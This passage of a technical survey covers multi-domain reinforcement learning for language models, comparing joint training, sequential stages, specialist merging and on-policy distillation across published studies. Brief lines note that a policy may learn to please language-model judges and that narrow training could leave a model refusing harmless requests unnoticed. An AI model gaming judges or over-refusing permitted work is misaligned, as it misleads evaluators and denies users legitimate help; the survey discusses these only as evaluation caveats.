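Two choices by Cheng and colleagues make interference harder to see in their results. They report the checkpoint with the best average score, which can hide later losses, such as the fall on HumanEval in their run on hard mathematics problems. They also colour each column from its lowest score to its highest, so a strong colour can represent a small difference.

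Their explanation is that Qwen2.5 saw a great deal of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning, so training on almost anything brings out those skills, while less familiar skills have to be taught. They didn't measure what the model had seen, so this is a hypothesis. Answer formats could also explain part of the pattern, because a policy trained only on mathematics never practises the formats that Guru's logic and simulation tasks require. But format can't explain the whole pattern, because table answers use the same format as mathematics answers, and table tasks still needed their own training data.

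Answer format probably affects scores on the logic puzzles. Three 7-billion-parameter models that other groups trained on mathematics or general science questions scored 1 per cent or less on Guru's zebra puzzles, compared with 39.4 per cent for the model trained on all of Guru. The test gives partial credit, so even a poor guess should earn something if the verifier can parse it. Scores this close to zero therefore suggest that the verifier usually couldn't parse these models' answers.

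### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found more conflict between domains. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and puzzles, separately and in every combination. The mathematics data included Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and the puzzles included Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying. The table gives average scores for runs that started from the base model. The code score in the last row is calculated from the paper's other averages.

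| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
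| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

Mathematics and puzzles helped each other, and training on all three domains gave the best overall average. But puzzle scores were highest after training on puzzles alone, and were 12 points lower with the full mixture.

The effects of training on single domains didn't predict the effects of training on pairs. Training on mathematics alone lowered the code score by 3.2 points and training on puzzles alone raised it by 3.9, but training on both lowered it by 22.6. Adding code data to the mix removed this loss.

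Some of these changes probably do not reflect changes in skill. HumanEval and MBPP both test the ability to write short Python programs, but when Li and colleagues trained the base model on ordinary mathematics problems without Countdown, its score rose from 70.1 to 82.0 on HumanEval and fell from 64.8 to 39.2 on MBPP. The researchers put three worked examples in the MBPP prompts and none in the HumanEval prompts, so the model may have become worse at handling prompts that contain examples.

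The gain on puzzles from code training is also suspect. It comes entirely from ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic grid puzzles, where the base model's score rose from 0.3 to 31.2. The instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 31.5 before any of this reinforcement learning. Code training probably taught the base model to present its answers in a format the grader could read.

### The same model with another template

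Li and colleagues tested this sensitivity directly. They trained models on Knights and Knaves with one prompt template, the text placed around each question, then tested them with that template and two others. These are the results for the training template and for the standard Qwen template:

| Model trained on Knights and Knaves | Test | Before training | Training template | Qwen template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
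| From the base model | MBPP | 64.8 | 51.8 | 64.4 |
| From the base model | ZebraLogicBench | 0.3 | 30.7 | 0.6 |
| From the instruct model | MATH-500 | 69.0 | 73.2 | 1.8 |
| From the instruct model | HumanEval | 82.9 | 74.4 | 32.9 |

After puzzle training, the base model appears to lose 13 points on MBPP when tested with the training template, but almost none with the Qwen template. The instruct model's mathematics score rises by 4 points or falls by 67, depending on the template. Neither template is right for every test, because each makes some abilities look lost. Testing with only one template therefore can't show whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped using it under that prompt.

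### Five specialists and one mixed model

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reduces this problem by first applying supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million example answers. The researchers then used GRPO to train five specialists for 400 steps each, one each for mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. They also trained one mixed model for 1,000 steps on all five datasets. Finally, they combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, using each specialist as the teacher for its domain.

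| Test | Start | Maths | Coding | Science | Instructions | Tools | Distilled | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 58.9 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
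| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFEval | 79.5 | 80.6 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 90.9 | 81.3 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench | 38.4 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool calls) | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

Training in one domain caused almost no interference with the others here. Of the table's 36 scores for specialists outside their own domain, only three are below the starting score, by at most 0.7 points. Some of the gains are large. Instruction-following training raised the AIME 2024 score by 11.8 points, more than science or coding training did, although it rewarded the model only for obeying constraints. The mathematics specialist scored higher than the science specialist on both science tests, perhaps because those tests depend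 heavily on calculation.

The tool-use scores show why the two measures at the start of this section can give different results. Training on any other single domain changed the BFCL score by at most 0.6 points, but the mixed model beat the tool specialist by 1.6. If the software drew prompts in proportion to the size of each dataset, the mixed model saw about 15,000 tool-use prompts, counting repeats, while the specialist saw 51,200. Across all nine tests, the mixed model beat the specialist for the relevant domain on six, and fell behind on both coding tests and, slightly, on GPQA-Diamond.

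The mixed model leads the mathematics specialist by 3 points on average on AIME 2025, but the difference varies by problem. In the listed scores, the mixed model does better on 12 problems, worse on nine and the same on nine (the paper's text gives 16, 11 and three). Its gains on just four problems add up to more than the whole net gain, so the result is weaker evidence of a general improvement in mathematics than the 3-point lead suggests.

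The paper also compares how the five training runs changed the model's parameters. Typically, 45 to 48 per cent of the parameters changed in either of two specialists were changed in both, compared with 18 per cent for random changes of the same extent. Where the changes overlapped, they pointed in modestly similar directions overall, though gradients may still have conflicted at individual steps.

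### The cost of mixing and of combining specialists

The mixed model averaged 61.2 over the nine tests and the distilled model 61.6, too close to separate without repeated runs. The costs were further apart:

| | Steps | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists | 2,000 | 15,779 |
| Distillation | 300 | 1,452 |
| Specialists and distillation | 2,300 | 17,230 |
| Mixed training | 1,000 | 10,051 |

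Mixed training took 58.3 per cent of the GPU hours because it used half as many reinforcement learning steps. Its average step took more GPU hours than an average specialist step (10.1 against 7.9).

The researchers also compared the mixed model with five specialists that they trained for 200 steps each and then combined. The mixed model scored 61.2 and the combined specialists scored 57.0. They call the two budgets similar, and the total number of steps is the same. But if compute per step stays constant throughout training, the shorter specialist runs would take about 7,900 GPU hours, not counting the work of combining them, while mixed training took 10,051. Some of the 4.2-point lead may come from the extra computation.

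Unlike distillation, merging specialists' parameters directly needs no further training, but the score depends on the merging method. A plain average scored 53.7, while Ties-merging, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts in the direction of the rest, reached 61.0. Merging can also create conflicts between specialists. Combining the coding specialist with the mathematics specialist lowered its LiveCodeBench v5 score from 65.0 to 60.4, while combining it with the tool specialist raised the score to 66.5. The researchers suggest that specialists combine well when their token probabilities are close to those of the merged model. They set the threshold for "close" by hand and say that it needs further study.

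### A loss the benchmarks missed

The mixed model did much worse on a skill that none of the nine tests measure. *To Mix or To Merge* had each model judge its own work in two ways. In outcome verification, the model saw the final answer and decided whether it was correct. In process verification, it saw only the reasoning and decided whether that was enough to support a correct answer. These are the averages over four tests:

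| Model | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics specialist | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Coding specialist | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Science specialist | 75.4 | 83.2 |
| Instruction specialist | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Tool specialist | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| Parameters merged | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Distilled | 78.9 | 81.0 |
| Mixed | 73.9 | 58.1 |

The paper attributes the mixed model's low process score to interference between domains. But the mixed model trained for 1,000 steps, while each specialist trained for only 400, and the paper gives no scores from the middle of the mixed run. The longer training alone could have caused the low score.

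Formatting may also explain the worst result, 27.5 on IFEval. The mixed model's answers were right 93.5 per cent of the time on that test. If the process score is the share of correct verdicts, at least 66 per cent of all verdicts must have been rejections of correct answers. The grading program counts a missing or unreadable verdict as a rejection, so the model may often have failed to write its verdict in the required form, or it may have become a poor judge. Reading a sample of the verdicts would show which happened.

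### Prompts and rewards varied separately

Comparisons between mathematics and chat usually change both the domain and the type of reward, since mathematics training uses a verifier and chat training uses a reward model. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO, using 5,000 prompts per run from competition mathematics, general questions from the web, or open-ended conversation. They did not give the reward model reference answers.

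| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
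| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier and reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 59.6 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH-500 and HumanEval, training on chat with a reward model nearly matched training on mathematics with a verifier, although only 4.4 per cent of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The gap was larger on AIME and MBPP, where mathematics training led by 2.6 and 4.7 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from the preferences it was trained on.

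Performance on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which test open-ended conversation, depended on both the prompts and the reward. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 with mathematics prompts and 12.7 with web prompts. Chat prompts added still more. Answers to a mathematics problem differ little in ways that a reader would care about, so training on them with a reward model teaches the language model less about conversation.

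The conversation tests use a language model as judge, so the policy may have learned to please judges in general. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but ranked the runs in the same order. On AlpacaEval 2, it gave 21.9 to the chat run and 8.9 to the run trained on mathematics with a verifier. The chat run also remained well ahead on Arena-Hard after correction for length and formatting, at 77.0 against 62.8.

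Mixing in chat prompts did little harm to mathematics here, even though they replaced half of the mathematics prompts. The mixture scored higher on MATH-500 when a verifier scored the mathematics half, but the difference is within the variation between runs, since a second run with only the reward model scored 80.6. The verifier's lower AlpacaEval 2 score is a more reliable difference, because both runs with only the reward model scored above 52. Training with the verifier first and the reward model second reached 83.2 on MATH-500, but used twice as many steps.

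Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, report less favourable results for mathematics training. Public reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a test of varied user requests, though those models differ in many ways besides their prompts. The choice of starting model also helps to reconcile the two papers. Qwen3-4B-Base could barely hold a conversation, so almost any training helped. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics with a verifier raised AlpacaEval 2 only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat with a reward model raised it to 35.1.

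### NVIDIA's severe regressions

NVIDIA trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) on 21 environments at once. The model has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA writes that training on all the environments together gave stable gains, "whereas single-environment training leads to severe regressions on other benchmarks". It gives no figures with this statement and doesn't say there which environments it tried alone, how long those runs lasted or which scores fell.

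*To Mix or To Merge* is the closest public comparison, because it used open data from NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron 3 Nano and also began with a large supervised stage. Yet none of its specialists lost more than 0.7 points outside their own domain. The results of both studies support mixed training, but they differ on what happens without it. Four differences between the studies might explain why.

The effect of training on one domain on the others depends partly on the starting model. The clearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who used the same data and settings to train the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Countdown training lowered the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1 to 23.8, but the instruct model's only from 82.9 to 79.9. Code training lowered the base model's MATH-500 score by 5.6 points and raised the instruct model's by 3.0. Starting from an instruction-tuned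 model can also reduce the gains from training on other domains. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, every run raised Qwen3-4B-Base's HumanEval score by about 20 points or more, while no run raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's by more than 1.8. Differences in the starting model explain much of the disagreement among the small studies, but not NVIDIA's regressions, because NVIDIA had already trained Nemotron 3 Super on more than 7 million example answers.

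The length of a training run can reverse its measured effect on other domains. When Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics prompts, the HumanEval score fell from 58.5 to 7.3 per cent after one pass of only four batches, but reached 81.1 after five passes. They attribute the early scores to how quickly each run learned the response format. When Li and colleagues trained the instruct model on logic-grid puzzles, its Countdown score rose at first from 24.4, then fell to 2.5. Without knowing how long NVIDIA's runs were, we can't tell whether run length reversed the result there.

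**Breadth of evaluation.** NVIDIA's environments included safety, long documents and conversation. *To Mix or To Merge* tested only the five domains it trained on, so it couldn't have detected, for example, that a model had started refusing harmless requests. In its own results, mathematics training raised the GPQA-Diamond score from 42.7 to 58.5 but lowered process verification on the same questions from 73.4 to 56.2, a loss that the GPQA-Diamond score alone would not have revealed. This explanation fits NVIDIA's statement well, but no one can check it until NVIDIA names the benchmarks on which scores fell.

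**Shared format learning.** If training on any domain teaches a base model to finish its answers and put them in the required place, every domain will seem to help every other. The template results and the sudden rise on zebra puzzles support this explanation, as does the experiment by Xin and colleagues in which a format reward in mathematics improved predictions about Python programs. Yin and colleagues argue against it for MATH-500. They sorted the base model's errors and found correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer in only 1.8 per cent of cases, too few to account for gains of 6 to 8 points. However, they counted endless repetition as a reasoning error, so learning to stop may account for some of what they classify as better reasoning. On Arena-Hard, 25.6 per cent of the base model's answers reached the token limit, compared with 3.2 per cent or less for six of the models they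 trained from it.

The existing data can separate the effect of the starting model from that of the training data, because Li and colleagues changed one and kept the other fixed. The data can separate format from skill only in some cases, such as the MBPP loss that vanished with another template, and can't show which explanation applies to Nemotron 3 Super. For that, NVIDIA would need to publish single-environment runs from the same supervised checkpoint, with regular scores on all 21 environments and on some skills that no environment trains. Rerunning the tests whose scores fell, this time with a second template, would show how much of each regression was due to a change in format.

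## In what order and proportion to train the domains

A developer whose rewards work in each domain still has to decide how many prompts to take from each, and when to train on them. The developer can train on all the domains at once, in proportions that stay fixed or are adjusted automatically during the run. The alternatives are to train on one domain after another, or to train a specialist for each domain and distil the specialists into one model. Large runs often combine these schedules. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on many domains at once, trained specialists from the resulting checkpoint, and then distilled the specialists back into that checkpoint.

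### All domains at once

In joint training, the policy works on every domain throughout the run. In the notation of *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), the goal is to maximise a weighted sum

$$J = \mu_1 \bar r_1 + \mu_2 \bar r_2 + \dots + \mu_M \bar r_M$$

where $\bar r_m$ is the policy's average reward in domain $m$, $\mu_m$ is the probability of drawing a prompt from that domain, and the probabilities add up to 1. The shares work like exchange rates. NVIDIA trained its reasoning specialist on batches with 90 per cent science, 5 per cent mathematics and 5 per cent programming, so one point of reward in science counts as much in this sum as 18 points in mathematics. Pass rates, answer lengths and gradients change a domain's real influence, but the shares are what the developer sets directly.

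For Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA added a curriculum that presented the prompts left after pass-rate filtering in order of difficulty.

Training from easy to hard makes better use of the rollouts. Suppose the policy solves an easy prompt 80 per cent of the time at the start of training and 98 per cent at the end, while its pass rate on a hard prompt rises from 2 to 20 per cent. If the policy sees the easy prompt early and the hard one late, 97 per cent of groups of 16 rollouts for each prompt will contain both right and wrong answers. In the opposite order, only 28 per cent will.

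The developer should sort each domain's prompts by difficulty separately. If the mathematics prompts are mostly easier than the coding prompts, a single sorted list puts mathematics first and code last, and the run accidentally trains the domains sequentially.

A fixed order also goes out of date as the policy's pass rates drift from the starting model's. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead updated the selection of problems during mathematics training. After each pass through the data, they removed the problems that the policy had always or never solved. They returned each hard problem with a probability of 10 per cent, in case the policy had since learned to solve it, and each easy one with a probability of 1 per cent, in case the policy had forgotten how. About 90 per cent of the training samples then gave a learning signal.

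Finishing training with hard prompts may hurt performance in other domains. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, training on harder mathematics problems hurt coding performance. Joint training gives some protection against this because the model keeps training on code.

Joint training can combine different kinds of rewards. DeepSeek added preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's second stage, whereas *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a stage that used verifiers and preference rewards together from the start. NVIDIA generated 16 rollouts per prompt and raised the limit on answer length from 80,000 tokens to 128,000.

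The main practical problem with mixing domains is that some answers take much longer to check than others. A rule can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but a program has to be run. In one of Wang and colleagues' coding runs, checking a batch of 1,024 programs took 1,172 seconds on average, and still took 416 seconds after they made the checks asynchronous. In a mixed batch, finished mathematics answers may have to wait for the code checks before the next update. The domains also have to share settings such as the learning rate, which Wang and colleagues set higher for code than for conversation.

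In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) limited the problem by mixing only similar domains. One stage of their training combined 55 per cent multiple-choice science questions, 30 per cent tool use and 15 per cent structured output, which have similar answer lengths and checking times. Over about 70 steps, the model improved on tests of knowledge, tool use and instruction following, and the researchers saw no losses on their other benchmarks. They trained on long documents separately because adding other domains to that stage lowered scores on unrelated tests.

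### Sampling that adapts during the run

The mixture of domains in an update can differ from the one chosen. Many training systems are asynchronous, which means that they update the policy as soon as enough rollouts are ready instead of waiting for all of them, so domains with short rollouts supply more than their share. In the first batch of completed rollouts that *Apriel-Reasoner* reports, which had 2,928 rollouts, function calls made up 20.5 per cent against a target of 10 per cent, and logic puzzles made up 5.7 per cent against a target of 15 per cent.

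How long the mixture stays distorted depends on how the software schedules rollouts. Suppose it runs 100 at a time, reserving 50 places for tool calls that take one minute and 50 for logic puzzles that take four. Each minute, 50 tool calls finish but only 12.5 logic puzzles on average, so an intended 50:50 mixture becomes 80:20 for the whole run.

If the software instead fills each free place with a prompt from either domain at random, no logic puzzles finish in the first three minutes. The finished rollouts later settle at 50:50, with logic puzzles occupying 80 of the 100 places. The skew then lasts only if the software discards rollouts that finish too late. The skew in *Apriel-Reasoner*'s first batch is therefore weak evidence of how far the mixture would have drifted over a whole run.

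*Apriel-Reasoner* corrects the mixture by adjusting how often the software draws each domain until the completed rollouts match the targets. The software draws prompts uniformly within each domain. If the correction were the target divided by the observed share, the software would draw logic puzzles about 2.6 times as often as before and function calls about half as often. The mixture of completed rollouts reached its targets and stayed there. But the paper acknowledges that this doesn't replace a comparison of accuracy with and without the correction, so it is unknown whether the method produces a better model.

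Other samplers change the targets. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes agents that operate software through its graphical interface, with each kind of application as a domain. Part of every batch follows the domain shares of the training data, and the rest goes to domains with low recent success rates, up to a cap for each domain. This adaptive part is used only when at least two domains have reliable success-rate estimates and at least one of those domains has a low rate. Any budget it can't use goes back to ordinary sampling.

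This method assumes that more practice will help where success is low. But a domain can also have a low success rate because its tasks are impossible or its verifier rejects correct answers, and the sampler would use extra rollouts on groups that give no signal. The cap limits this waste but doesn't fix the cause. A developer could reduce the waste further by tracking the share of zero-variance groups, and by checking a domain's tasks and verifier when its success rate stays at zero.

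### From general to specialised

Wang and colleagues trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on one kind of task at a time, a method they call Cascade RL. They started with conversation, followed by instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. Conversation came first because its reward model discourages long and repetitive answers, which leaves more of the token limit for useful reasoning.

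The obvious danger is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new task overwrites an old skill. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why it should be limited here:

- The policy trains on its own answers, so it keeps using old behaviours as long as they remain useful. In supervised training, examples from earlier domains disappear unless the developer adds them again.
- Reinforcement learning raises the expected reward and doesn't force the policy to copy an exact sequence of tokens, so skills that still earn a reward tend to survive.
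- The rewards mostly agree. For example, less repetition and fewer invented facts help in nearly every domain.
- The researchers kept the domains' prompts as separate as they could and put general domains first, so that general habits wouldn't overwrite specialised skills.

The first reason applies less broadly than it seems to. During the coding stage, the policy answers only coding problems, so no reward measures whether it can still hold a conversation. The scores after each stage are better evidence. They come from the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without a reasoning section. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

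| After stage | ArenaHard (chat) | IFEval (instructions) | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| Conversation | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Competitive programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
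| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

After the instruction-following stage, only the ArenaHard score in the table falls more than 2.1 points below its earlier peak. It loses 3.1 points in total before recovering slightly. The largest gain in competitive programming, 10.5 points, comes from the conversation stage, although the researchers had removed mathematics and programming-contest prompts from it. They did so because the reward model judges answers to such prompts less reliably than a verifier does. In an early experiment, leaving the mathematics prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 result by 2 per cent.

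The conversation stage also lowered the model's IFEval score by 20.7 points, so reinforcement learning doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to prompts that resembled those in IFEval and a reward model that scored pleasing answers above ones that strictly followed the instructions. The next stage more than recovered the loss, but only because it trained instruction following directly, so a domain without its own later stage might not have recovered.

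Instruction-following training can lower the quality of answers, because its checks don't measure quality. For the models that always write out their reasoning, Wang and colleagues used a gated reward, in which an answer that breaks any instruction earns 0 and one that follows them all earns 1 plus a quality score between 0 and 1 from the reward model. After this training, the ArenaHard score fell by 3.6 points for the smaller of these models and 2.9 for the larger.

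Separate stages also make it easier to tune each domain. In mathematics, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter models with a limit of 24,000 tokens, then 32,000, then 40,000. The policy learned to cut unnecessary reasoning under the shortest limit, and the longest raised accuracy on the hardest AIME problems from about 30 to 40 per cent. The researchers also found that a reward of −1 for mixing languages, which they used in mathematics, hurt performance in code, and that a reward of 0 solved the problem. They suspect that the penalty made wrong answers in a single language score above average in groups with no correct answer, just as a format penalty can.

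We can't tell from the stage scores whether joint training would have done better or worse. The general-to-specialised order also turned out not to be a fixed rule.

### Why the second version changed the order

Wang and colleagues tried putting instruction following before conversation and got much worse results. Yet Yang and colleagues, from the same NVIDIA team, chose that order for the next version, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses 3 billion for each token. Their full sequence was:

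1. Instruction following, for about 180 steps.
2. The mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output, for about 70 steps.
3. Distillation from three earlier checkpoints, for 40 to 50 steps.
4. Conversation, for about 30 steps.
5. Long documents, for about 30 steps.
6. Competitive programming, then software engineering.

Instruction-following training still made conversation worse, but conversation training now had almost no effect on instruction following. It therefore made sense to train instruction following first and then use conversation training to recover the lost conversation quality. Starting with instruction following also produced a strong teacher for the distillation stage.

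The new reward model may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues had predicted that a large generative reward model could handle strict instructions better than their original one. Yang and colleagues used such a model, but they also cut conversation training from 800 steps to about 30 and added a KL penalty of 0.03. Either of those changes would limit forgetting, so the result doesn't show which of the three changes mattered. Since the result differed, a developer who changes the reward model, the length of a stage or the starting model should test the order again.

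### Ordering by measured transfer

Instead of relying on a rule such as "general first", developers can measure how training on each domain affects the others and work out an order from that. Li and colleagues do this in *OMNI-THINKER*. They train one copy of the model on each domain and record the change in the logarithm of its accuracy on every other domain, which they call *backward transfer*. Their prediction rests on two assumptions:

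- Training on a domain brings its accuracy to the same level whatever came before.
- Training on domain $i$ always changes the log accuracy on domain $k$ by the same amount, $b_{ik}$.

If $a_k$ is the accuracy on domain $k$ straight after its own stage, the final accuracy is then

$$\log(\text{final accuracy on } k) = \log a_k + \sum_{i \text{ trained after } k} b_{ik}$$

When domains are trained one after another, each is harmed only by the stages that follow it, so the domains that later training harms least should go first. Suppose that training on writing reduces code accuracy by 5 per cent, while training on code reduces writing quality by 20 per cent. Code should then come first, because the model loses 5 per cent of its code accuracy instead of 20 per cent of its writing quality.

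For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the method put code first, followed by mathematics, general questions and creative writing, and predicted that the reverse order would be worst. Li and colleagues report average gains of 6.2 per cent over joint training and 12.4 per cent over merging the parameters of specialist models. On general questions, the ordered run scored 52.2, against 48.8 for joint training and 49.8 for merging.

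Other evidence is less favourable. When Liang and colleagues used Omni-Thinker as a baseline for CGPO, it barely beat ordinary mixing. The assumption of constant transfer is also doubtful. In the mathematics, code and puzzle experiments described earlier, the effects of training on single domains didn't predict the effects of training on pairs. *OMNI-THINKER* calls its model a toy approximation, and attributes errors in its predictions for open-ended tasks to changes in entropy.

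Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested this more directly in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six negotiation tasks: dividing items (Deal-or-No-Deal), dividing camping supplies (CaSiNo), haggling over prices (Craigslist and Marketplace), agreeing on a job contract (Job Interview) and scheduling a meeting (Calendar). Every task has a score from 0 to 1.

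In one study, researchers first trained a specialist for each task. Craigslist training raised the Marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.491, while Calendar training lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. They therefore put Calendar first, where it couldn't damage skills the model hadn't yet learned, and Craigslist directly before Marketplace. They put Job Interview last because training on other tasks tended to lower its score.

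They compared this order with a random one and with one that reversed these choices. All three runs started from the same checkpoint and had the same budget, with up to 200 steps per task.

| Task | Order based on transfer | Random order | Reversed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-or-No-Deal | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| CaSiNo | 0.482 | 0.465 | 0.443 |
| Craigslist | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.497 |
| Job Interview | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.471 |
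| Calendar | 0.742 | 0.541 | 0.641 |
| Marketplace | 0.803 | 0.783 | 0.698 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.585 | 0.562 |

The paper's table gives 0.578 as the average for the random order, but the six scores average 0.585, which is close to the 0.584 reported in the paper's text.

The averages support the view that order matters, but Calendar accounts for nearly four fifths of the transfer-based order's lead over the random order. Without Calendar, the lead shrinks from 0.042 to 0.011. The transfer data doesn't fully explain the Calendar result. Training on CaSiNo raised the Calendar score from 0.621 to 0.733 during the transfer-based run, but by only 0.030 when the original model was trained on CaSiNo. The reported spreads come from repeated tests of the same models, not repeated training runs, so another run with the same order might give a noticeably different result.

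### Specialists distilled into one model

Distillation avoids the question of order while the specialists learn, because each of them trains separately. The student then learns from them through on-policy distillation, with each specialist as the teacher for its own domain. For token $y_t$ in one of the student's answers, with $c_t$ standing for the prompt and everything written so far, the advantage is

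$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability and $\pi_S$ the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is 1.10, and the update makes the token more probable. If the teacher gives it only 0.02, the advantage is −2.30. Where the two agree, it is zero.

Unlike GRPO, distillation scores each token separately. It needs no verifier and only one answer per prompt, so zero-variance groups can't occur. But the formula doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes as readily as its skills.

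Yang and colleagues used distillation midway through their training sequence to recover performance lost in earlier stages. Their mathematics teacher was the model from before reinforcement learning, because later stages had shortened the model's reasoning and could weaken its mathematics. On the hard prompts in ArenaHard v2, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while preference training reached 81.7 after 100 steps and 80.7 after 160. The comparison doesn't count the training of the conversation teacher, which had already gone through preference training.

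### Nemotron 3.5 Super's two stages

NVIDIA used distillation to combine a larger set of specialists. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the student was the checkpoint after 120 steps of joint training, from which NVIDIA had also branched the teachers. The software sends each prompt to the teacher for its domain:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic teacher | 35% | – |
| Reasoning teacher | 25% | – |
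| Alignment (chat) teacher | 20% | 30% |
| Vision tool-use teacher | 15% | 20% |
| Vision reasoning teacher | – | 20% |
| Video teacher | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |
| Prompts per step | 512 | 1,024 |
| Steps | 30 | 40 |

NVIDIA split the training into stages because benchmarks improved at different rates, and some peaked within a few steps and then declined. In a single run with all the teachers, the faster domains would pass their peak before chat and vision had caught up. Stage 1 therefore gives most of its prompts to agentic tasks and reasoning, which improved quickly. Stage 2 drops those two teachers and trains mainly on chat and vision.

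The frozen copy, which NVIDIA calls a *self-anchor*, protects the student's existing skills by serving as the teacher for environments that no specialist covers. At the start of a stage, the student and its copy are identical, so the advantage on these prompts is zero. If the student later lowers a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, that token's advantage becomes 0.69, which pushes its probability back up. In stage 2, the copy is taken from the end of stage 1 and is the teacher for the agentic and reasoning prompts. This helps the student keep those skills without pushing it further towards the old teachers.

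Stage 2 also softens the teachers' corrections. It replaces the teacher's probability with a mixture of 20 per cent teacher and 80 per cent student, which changes the advantage to

$$A_t = \log\!\left(0.2\,\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_S(y_t \mid c_t)} + 0.8\right)$$

The advantage can't fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22, however low a probability the teacher gives a token. Without this limit, a token would get −4.6 if the teacher's probability for it were a hundredth of the student's. Positive corrections shrink too, from 1.10 to 0.34 in the example above. NVIDIA says the limit on negative corrections stabilises training once the student has learned from a first round of teachers.

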